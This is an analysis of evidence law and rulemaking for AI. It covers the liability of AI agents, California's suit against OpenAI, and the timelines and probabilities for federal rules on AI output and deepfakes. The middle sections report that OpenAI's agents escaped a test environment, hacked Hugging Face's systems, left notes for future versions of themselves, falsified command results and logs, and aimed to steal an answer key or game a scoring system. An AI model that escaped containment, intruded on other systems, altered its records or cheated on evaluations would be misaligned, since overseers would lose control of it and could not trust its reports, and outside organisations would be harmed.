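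For an ordinary negligence claim, the customer may not need to know why the agent chose the flour. She can argue that a careful bakery would have blocked ingredients containing nuts or had a person approve new suppliers. She does need to prove someone's state of mind for fraud and, in many states, for punitive damages. Civil Rule 9(b) lets her allege "conditions of a person's mind" in general terms, but at trial she must identify whose mind it was.

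Singapore's highest court faced a simpler version of this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a glitch on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. The validity of the deals depended partly on whether the trader who profited had known about the mistake. Most of the judges looked at what the trader's programmer had known. That was workable because the program always did the same thing in the same conditions. But nobody wrote an instruction telling the bakery's agent to accept hazelnuts for a discount, so its developer's state of mind is much less informative.

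### California's suit against OpenAI

A much larger case now raises many of the same issues. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. California evidence law governs the case, but it resembles the federal rules on most of these points.

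Bonta's main theory makes the agents' state of mind less important. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. California can try to prove this through what employees knew and decided. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging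 Face hack*).

In its suit against OpenAI, California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and court-ordered changes, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If the state wins, the court may have to decide how to count violations when hundreds of agents took part.

An earlier suit depends more on what the agents wrote. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in September, alleging that OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems or caused others to. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint cites agents' written reasoning, including one agent's description of the plan as "clearly infrastructure hacking". LASST also relies on a California law, in effect since January 2026, that bars defendants who developed or used an AI system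 from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Even without that defense in play, LASST still has to prove knowledge for its hacking claim. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Reasoning like the agents' would be strong evidence against a human hacker, but it is much weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew. The court may never reach this question, because LASST must first show that it suffered an injury of its own. It cites dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefings about the incident. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" and that Hugging Face is not a party to it.

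Preservation of evidence should be less contentious. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all material related to the break-in and warned of sanctions if it did not. Their letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), specifically covers notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself. After receiving the letter, it would be hard for OpenAI to claim that it did not expect a lawsuit.

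A subpoena that Alabama's Attorney General issued later that month, *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), shows how awkwardly standard forms fit AI agents. It takes its definition of a document from Evidence Rule 1001, which includes words and numbers in any form. That easily covers an agent's notes, and arguably the billions of numbers that make up a model. But the subpoena also requires OpenAI to identify every "employee, officer, and agent" involved, with contact details, while elsewhere using "agent" for AI systems. If a document is missing, OpenAI must name its author. It must also supply electronic documents as images of letter-size pages, a strange format for the logs of hundreds of agents.

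California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little beyond public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one. Now that there is a lawsuit, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

A technician should check agents' logs for tampering before certifying them as accurate. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 7% contained command results that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the researchers saw were tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some logs, but the researchers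 found no successful changes to the source of the transcripts they examined, so those transcripts look usable.

The transcripts also show that the agents gave different reasons for the intrusion. The attorneys general wrote that it was intended to steal an answer key. Greenblatt found that some agents did want solutions, but the most common stated reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring system. Both are cheating, and the difference may not affect liability, but it shows that it is risky to infer a single purpose for hundreds of agents.

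A California court could probably admit the agents' transcripts over a hearsay objection. In 2014 the California Supreme Court held, in a case about red-light cameras, that the state's evidence law does not treat a machine's output as a statement. The researchers' report could be harder to admit because people wrote it, and the state might have to call them as witnesses.

### Which gaps could the rules committees close?

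No federal rules committee appears to have taken up the conduct of AI agents. Even if one did, the Rules Enabling Act would prevent it from addressing some of the biggest questions, because a rule cannot change anyone's substantive rights.

| Question | Main source of law now | Where it fits badly | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the agent's act? | State contract and injury law | Acts that no user directed | Legislatures and courts |
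| Whose knowledge or intent counts? | The law behind each claim | The agent had information that no person had | Legislatures and courts |
| What if the agent destroys its log? | Civil Rule 37(e) | Severe penalties depend on the party's intent | Civil rules committee |
| Can the jury see its reasoning? | Evidence Rule 801 | A company may offer its agent's self-serving entries | Evidence committee |
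| Who explains its decision? | Civil Rule 30(b)(6), Evidence Rule 702 | No witness has first-hand knowledge | Both committees, in part |
| Are conversations with an AI protected? | Case law on privilege, Civil Rule 26(b)(3) | Early rulings differ | Congress for federal privilege, civil rules committee for work product |

The committees could not get around the limit by telling judges to presume that a company authorized everything its agent did. When a claim rests on state law, as the bakery customer's does, state law decides what effect such a presumption has, under Evidence Rule 302. The committees could, however, require companies to disclose early in a case that an agent was involved, which model it used and where its logs are. Judges can already ask for those details, because the lawyers' planning conference under Civil Rule 26(f) covers the preservation of electronic information.

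## When could federal rules on AI take effect, and would that be soon enough?

The earliest realistic date for a federal evidence rule on AI is December 1, 2029, and the chance of meeting it is about 15%. The evidence committee has not yet decided that it wants a rule, and the remaining steps would take about 31 months. If federal defenders are right that prosecutors already use AI output without an expert, a rule in 2029 would come too late for some of their clients. It might still come early enough to deal with deepfakes in federal court.

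### The calendar to December 2029

The committee's next practical chance to send a draft out for comment is its spring 2027 meeting, which would lead to publication in August 2027. The committee apparently did not vote in October 2026, but this caused no delay, because a draft approved then would have been published at the same time.

| Step | Date if the committee votes in spring 2027 |
|---|---|
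| Standing Committee approves publication | June 2027 |
| Public comment | August 2027 to February 2028 |
| Both committees give final approval | Spring and June 2028 |
| Judicial Conference approves | September 2028 |
| Supreme Court sends the rule to Congress | By May 1, 2029 |
| Rule takes effect | December 1, 2029 |

Each further year of waiting moves the last date by a year, so a vote in spring 2030 would lead to December 2032.

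Other estimates agree with this calendar. In May 2026 Furman said a deepfake rule published that summer would take effect in December 2028, but the committee then postponed its decision by a year. Bloomberg Law wrote eight days later that Rule 707, in any form, was more than three years from taking effect, so the earliest possible December 1 is in 2029. In 2024, according to Law360, Delfino criticized the committee's caution and predicted that judges would wait at least three to five years for new tools against deepfakes. December 2029 is slightly beyond the end of that range.

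The rulemaking calendar is dependable once a draft has support. The Supreme Court sent the amendment on witnesses' earlier statements to Congress on April 8, 2026, in time for it to take effect that December as planned. The 2025 government shutdown did little to disrupt the schedule. Attendees at that November's meeting complained that staff furloughs had slowed the committee's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues* (2025), but the comment period on Rule 707 still closed on time.

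The committee began work on AI in October 2023. A rule that took effect in December 2029 would have taken just over six years, compared with ten for electronic discovery. A rule that took effect in December 2032 would still have taken slightly less time than electronic discovery did.

### How likely is a rule by 2029 or 2032?

The estimates below are for a national evidence rule written for AI output or alleged AI fakes, whether it comes from the committees or Congress. An amendment to Rule 11 on invented citations would not count. There are too few comparable proposals to calculate the odds, so the estimates are judgments based on how recent drafts have fared.

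| What has to happen for a rule in 2029 | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Evidence committee votes in spring 2027 to publish a draft | 30% |
| Standing Committee agrees | 90% |
| Draft gets through public comment without needing a second round | 60% |
| Judicial Conference, Supreme Court and Congress let it through on time | 80% |

Multiplied together, these give about 13%. The small chance that Congress enacts a rule itself raises the total to about 15%.

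The first step is the most doubtful. In May 2026 members agreed unanimously to keep working on Rule 707, and most preferred the same redraft. But they also agreed to "dramatically delay action" (Overley, 2026, *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*). The later report that officials were close to mothballing the project suggests that the October meeting did little to advance it. The committee has also lost Judge Sullivan, who saw a need for a rule on AI output and whose term ended on September 30, 2026.

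The 60% figure for public comment reflects a mixed record. The old-documents amendment and the 2015 rule on lost data both went forward without a second round of comment, even though the committees had rewritten them heavily, but the only AI draft the committee has published did not go forward that way. The last step no longer looks like a formality, because in 2026 the Judicial Conference's Executive Committee intervened against two proposals, one on amicus briefs and one on past convictions. Law360 reported that the Justice Department withdrew its support for the proposal on past convictions. The department has opposed Rule 707 from the start.

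A federal rule on AI has about a 45% chance of taking effect by the end of 2032. The committee has four spring meetings at which it could vote to publish a draft early enough, and there is perhaps a 70% chance that it will. A published draft would then have perhaps a 60% chance of finishing in time, because one published in 2030 would leave no time for a second round of comment. Together these give 42%, and the possibility that Congress acts adds a little more.

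| When a federal evidence rule on AI takes effect | Probability |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 15% |
| 2030 to 2032 | 30% |
| After 2032 | 25% |
| Never | 30% |

The figure for "never" could easily be too low or too high. Judges may stretch Rules 702 and 901 until an amendment seems unnecessary, much as they accepted document-review software without one. But rejected proposals can come back. The tribal records amendment is now out for comment, more than a decade after the committee first passed it over.

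The spring 2027 meeting will change these odds more than any other scheduled event. A vote to publish would raise the chance of a rule by 2029 to a little over 40%. Without that vote, only Congress could put a rule in place by then, and the chance would fall to about 2%.

The Justice Department could also change its mind. It abstained when the committee voted to publish the amendment on earlier statements but supported the final version, according to the minutes of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025). New data might persuade it. The department has been preparing to survey administrative law judges, who decide matters such as claims for government benefits, about fabricated evidence, and officials hoped to have results by September 2026. Kira Antell, who described the project to the committee, agreed that surveying trial lawyers would be a useful next step.

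A Supreme Court case on AI evidence would probably delay a rule at first. According to Furman, the committee put aside a possible change to the rule on what experts may rely on in May 2026 because it expected the Court to settle a related dispute. *Daubert* shows that a Supreme Court decision can later lead to an amendment. A well-documented wrongful conviction based on AI output would speed up a rule and might also lead Congress to act.

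### How far could AI advance by then?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Suppose, for illustration, that the length models can handle starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months.

At that rate, the figure would double ten times in three years, multiplying it by 1,024 and turning 27 hours into nearly 14 years of full-time work. If each doubling took twice as long, the figure would double five times and grow 32-fold. The drafters would also have to stop well before the rule took effect. On the 2029 calendar, the Standing Committee would approve the final text in June 2028, which at the faster rate is about five doublings before any judge had to apply it.

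These numbers are not a sound basis for forecasting trouble in court, because METR's tasks are mostly software problems, many with answers that a computer can check, while trials are usually about disputed facts. Success half the time is also a poor guide to whether a jury should trust a face match. A judge needs the face-matching program's error rate on images like the one in the case.

For deepfakes, the relevant change has largely happened already. If people cannot tell recent fakes from genuine recordings, as Meta's Norder told the committee, jurors will not get much worse at it even if AI's software skills improve another thousandfold. From now on, it matters more how many people make fakes and how good a file history they can invent for them. Better models can even reduce some problems, as they apparently have with invented citations.

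AI may also advance more slowly than this. Some forecasters think AI won't outperform skilled professionals at most desk work for decades. If they are right, human experts will still do much of the work that Rule 702 covers long after 2032.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast its capabilities improve. The federal survey of deepfake disputes fits their view. Fewer than 2% of the judges who responded had seen such a dispute, although convincing fakes were already cheap to make. But invented citations spread through the courts within two years, because a lawyer could start using a chatbot without asking anyone. AI evidence will probably spread fastest where one person can produce it alone, such as a tenant with a recording or a detective with a search tool, and more slowly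 where a company or laboratory must approve it first.

Both sides of the committee have cited the speed of AI's development, one to argue for waiting and the other for moving ahead. In May 2026, Shapiro urged members to wait because the contest between the makers of fakes and the makers of detectors could look very different in two years. Furman thought the quick advances and the slow rulemaking process were reasons to consider publishing. Shapiro's argument is harder to accept as a general policy, because it will still apply in two years and the committee would never have a good time to act. It is more persuasive against a rule that depends on a particular detection method, which Draft Rule 901(c) does not.

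### What would count as soon enough?

A rule on unreliable AI output would come soon enough if it took effect before courts regularly convicted people on AI results that nobody had to justify. Owens told the committee that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence, while Shapiro said the problem had not yet appeared. Nobody has counted the cases, but if Owens is right, the rule is already late, and a defendant convicted in 2027 may get no benefit from a standard that takes effect in 2029. The wait is easier to defend in civil cases, because businesses can usually afford to investigate each other's software and a mistaken award of money is easier to correct than a prison term.

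A hasty rule would also hurt some people. Proskauer notes the concern that the need for costly technical experts would favor richer litigants. A defendant who wanted to use an AI analysis of traffic camera footage to support an alibi might have to find one too. The redraft lets a judge accept other proof of reliability only in exceptional circumstances, so its effect on poorer defendants is uncertain.

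The present standard becomes dangerous when deepfakes are common enough that juries often see them, and there is little sign of this in federal court. Riana Pfefferkorn, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said in 2024 that courts were handling the issue "ably enough". The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* reports no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. Offering a fake is a crime, and one committee member expected that to keep deterring people.

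But the committee would have to act well before the danger arrived. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of federal judges who have seen a deepfake challenge doubles each year from the survey's 1.6%. It would pass 10% in 2028. If the committee waited for that and voted in spring 2029, the rule would take effect in December 2031, about a year after the share passed 50%. Slower growth would leave more time, but there is no second survey from which to estimate the rate.

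State courts may need rules sooner. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Furman also expected more problems in state courts, and noted that states use the federal rules as a model. A delay in the federal rules therefore matters even if federal judges see few fakes, unless states write their own rules first.

The delay does less harm when someone falsely claims that a genuine recording is fake, a tactic the National Center for State Courts calls the "deepfake defense". The evidence committee observed in 2024 that, even without a special rule, judges already required some proof before looking into claims that someone had hacked digital evidence. Draft Rule 901(c) would make that practice uniform. But judges cannot easily adopt the draft's higher standard for credibly challenged items on their own.

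**AI agents.** No draft rule covers agents' conduct, so any date is more speculative. The projects compared earlier were studied for a median of about four years before publication. If a committee took up the subject in 2027 and needed that long, it would publish a draft in 2031, and the rule would take effect in December 2033. By then, California's suit against OpenAI and similar suits will probably have produced important rulings.

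A rule requiring companies to disclose AI agents' logs early in a lawsuit can wait for large public disputes, because state officials have already told OpenAI to keep its records. The rule is more urgent for an ordinary customer who learns that an agent placed an order only after the software company has deleted the log, since no later rule can recover it.

### Would a general rule last longer?

In 2024, the evidence committee said that a rule takes three years to enact and that, to avoid being obsolete by then, it must be general, "perhaps too general to be helpful". NAPCO's *The End of Reality?* (2025), an article for court leaders, suggests that rule changes might not be useful at all because deepfakes improve so fast. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) wanted the October symposium to consider whether the drafts could stay workable as the technology evolves.

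General rules have lasted well. Rule 702 does not mention any kind of machine, yet judges have applied it to experts who used chatbots. The 2006 discovery rules do not name specific devices and now cover an AI agent's logs. But judges must decide what general words mean, and they may disagree for years. Some courts resisted the 2000 version of Rule 702 for two decades, and judges still disagree about what an "accurate result" requires under Rule 901(b)(9).

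The two AI drafts mix general standards with more specific definitions, and the definitions are likely to become outdated first. Draft Rule 901(c) takes its definition of generative AI from an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. One member said he could not tell from the definition what it was meant to cover. Modern phones and editing programs may combine generative AI with older techniques, so the parties could argue about which one had changed a photograph. Furman's suggestion of covering every alleged fake would avoid that argument but unsettle the law on ordinary forgeries.

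Rule 707 has become more specific with revision. The published text covered anything "machine-generated", a term that would probably have outlasted "artificial intelligence", but commenters found it too broad. The redraft takes its definition of AI from a 2020 statute. That definition still works after the arrival of chatbots, mainly because it describes what a system does rather than how it does it. Both versions apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person, a more durable limit because it will make sense whatever the software is called.

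Committee notes can include more detail, but they also become outdated, since the committee can change a note only when it amends the rule. Capra proposed listing signs of fabrication, one of which is that the party offering an item is known to use generative AI tools. By 2029 that could be true of most people who own a phone, and it would then be almost no help to a judge. Missing original files should remain a useful sign for longer.

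It is probably best to put the burden of proof in the rule and leave technical advice to documents that can be revised every year. A standard such as "more likely than not" does not become obsolete when a new video generator comes out. This approach also answers much of NAPCO's objection, which is stronger against rules that tell judges how to detect a fake than against rules about who must prove what.

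### Keeping a draft ready

The committee hopes that Draft Rule 901(c) will be "ready to go without delay" if judges begin to need it, but on the ordinary calendar it would take years to come into effect. If courts began to see many fakes in June 2027, just after the spring votes, the committee would normally vote in spring 2028 and the rule would take effect in December 2030, three and a half years later.

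The committee could save a year by publishing the draft now, collecting comments and holding it before final approval. The rule could then take effect about 19 months after a spring vote, in December of the following year. But the public would be commenting on a problem that had barely appeared, and the comments might be out of date when the committee needed them. If members then changed the text substantially, they would normally have to publish it again and lose the time they had saved. Some members also dislike publishing a rule they are not ready to adopt.

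A shorter comment period could also save a year if the timing were right. Suppose the committee voted in fall 2027 and the Standing Committee approved publication in January 2028. With two or three months for comments instead of six, both committees could give final approval by that June, and the rule could take effect in December 2029 instead of December 2030. But fewer people would have time to respond, and public comments exposed the main faults in Rule 707.

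A rule can have some of its benefit before it takes effect, even if the rulemaking schedule stays the same. Judges used the 2006 discovery rules and the 2023 amendment on experts before they took effect. Proskauer already advises lawyers who plan to use AI evidence to prepare to show that the system works and explain how, because it expects the principles of Rule 702 to shape any final rule. Lawyers would have less reason to prepare for a draft that the committee has shelved.

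### Action by Congress

Congress can change the Evidence Rules at any time, and it could use the committee's own draft, as it did with the rule on accidental waiver of privilege. It could also pass a short law that lets an approved rule take effect before December 1. That would save at most seven months, the wait between the May 1 deadline and December 1.

In May 2026, Carolyn Dubay, the rules staff's chief counsel, told the committee that no pending bill would directly affect the Evidence Rules. If Congress did become interested, it might not accept the committee's wording. The House's 1995 version of Rule 702 covered only scientific experts, so it would have left out many of the people who now testify about software. Lawmakers responding to one notorious deepfake could make a similar mistake by covering video but not forged documents.

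### Interim and expiring rules

An interim rule would apply while the committees worked on a permanent one. After Congress rewrote bankruptcy law in 2005, bankruptcy courts adopted interim rules locally until national ones took effect three years later. Interim rules would be harder to adopt for evidence, because a local court rule cannot conflict with the national Evidence Rules. A court could use a local rule to require early notice of a deepfake claim, but not to raise the standard of proof. An interim version of Draft Rule 901(c) would need a statute, or a new power for the Supreme Court to issue temporary rules.

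Congress could give such a rule an end date, perhaps five years after it began. The deadline would force the committees to review a rule based on guesses about technology, and opponents might accept a temporary rule more readily than a permanent one. But lawyers would have to learn two new standards in a few years, and a retrial could take place under different rules from the first trial. The rule could also expire before its replacement took effect, as the pandemic powers for remote criminal hearings did nearly seven months before the permanent emergency rules began. That risk would be smaller if the end date were automatically extended when a replacement was already out for public comment.

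### Guidance and training

Guidance is the quickest option. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published two bench cards (short reference sheets) to help judges handle AI-generated evidence, according to Thomson Reuters.

The federal committee recently did something similar with its draft safeguards for judges who let jurors question witnesses. Some members of the Standing Committee worried that a rule would encourage the practice. Capra suggested sending the draft to the Federal Judicial Center, which put the safeguards in its handbook for trial judges. The committee could do the same with the advice in its two AI drafts. The questions about training data and validation in the Rule 707 note would help judges who are already applying Rule 702 to an expert, and the signs of fabrication in the other draft would help them decide whether a deepfake claim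 deserves a hearing.

Guidance has no legal force, so a defendant could not win an appeal just because the judge ignored it. It also cannot raise the low standard for authenticity, so judges could not apply the second step of Draft Rule 901(c) without an amendment. A good handbook also has a political drawback, because it makes it easier to argue that no rule is necessary. Even so, guidance would be useful whatever the committee decides, and the Federal Judicial Center could start work on it before the spring meeting.

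### Technical standards

A rule could also refer to a technical standard that engineers keep up to date. The most likely candidate comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Video Depositions in the AI Age Is Treacherous for Testimonies*. The coalition is developing content credentials, which are digitally signed records of a file's origin and edits. If someone later changes the file without updating the record, the record no longer matches the file.

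In the bakery case, a credential from the driver's phone could show that the phone recorded a video of the hot warehouse on a particular day. A new part of Rule 902 might let the bakery authenticate the video with that credential, without calling a witness. Rule 902(14) may already allow something close to this, because it accepts copied data that a qualified person has checked by a "process of digital identification".

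A credential can confirm a file's history, but a camera that films a fake scene on a screen will still produce a genuine credential. Many honest people will have recordings without credentials, because they used an old phone or because an app removed the credential when they sent the file. A judge who came to expect credentials might unfairly distrust these people. Forensic tools cannot yet fill that gap. In July 2025 the investigator Joseph Pochron said the technology for tracing a deepfake's chain of custody was not ready yet, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

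If a rule referred to a private standard, the people who write that standard would also gain influence over what juries see. Anderson, the OpenAI lawyer who told the committee that detection would fail, works with C2PA, and Norder has worked on content credentials at Meta. Their expertise is valuable, but their companies also sell or distribute the tools that make synthetic media. A rule that automatically adopted each new version of the standard would let the companies change part of the law of evidence without a public hearing, while a rule that named one version would go out of date. It would be safer to let judges consider a valid credential as one piece of evidence, and to attach no penalty to its absence.
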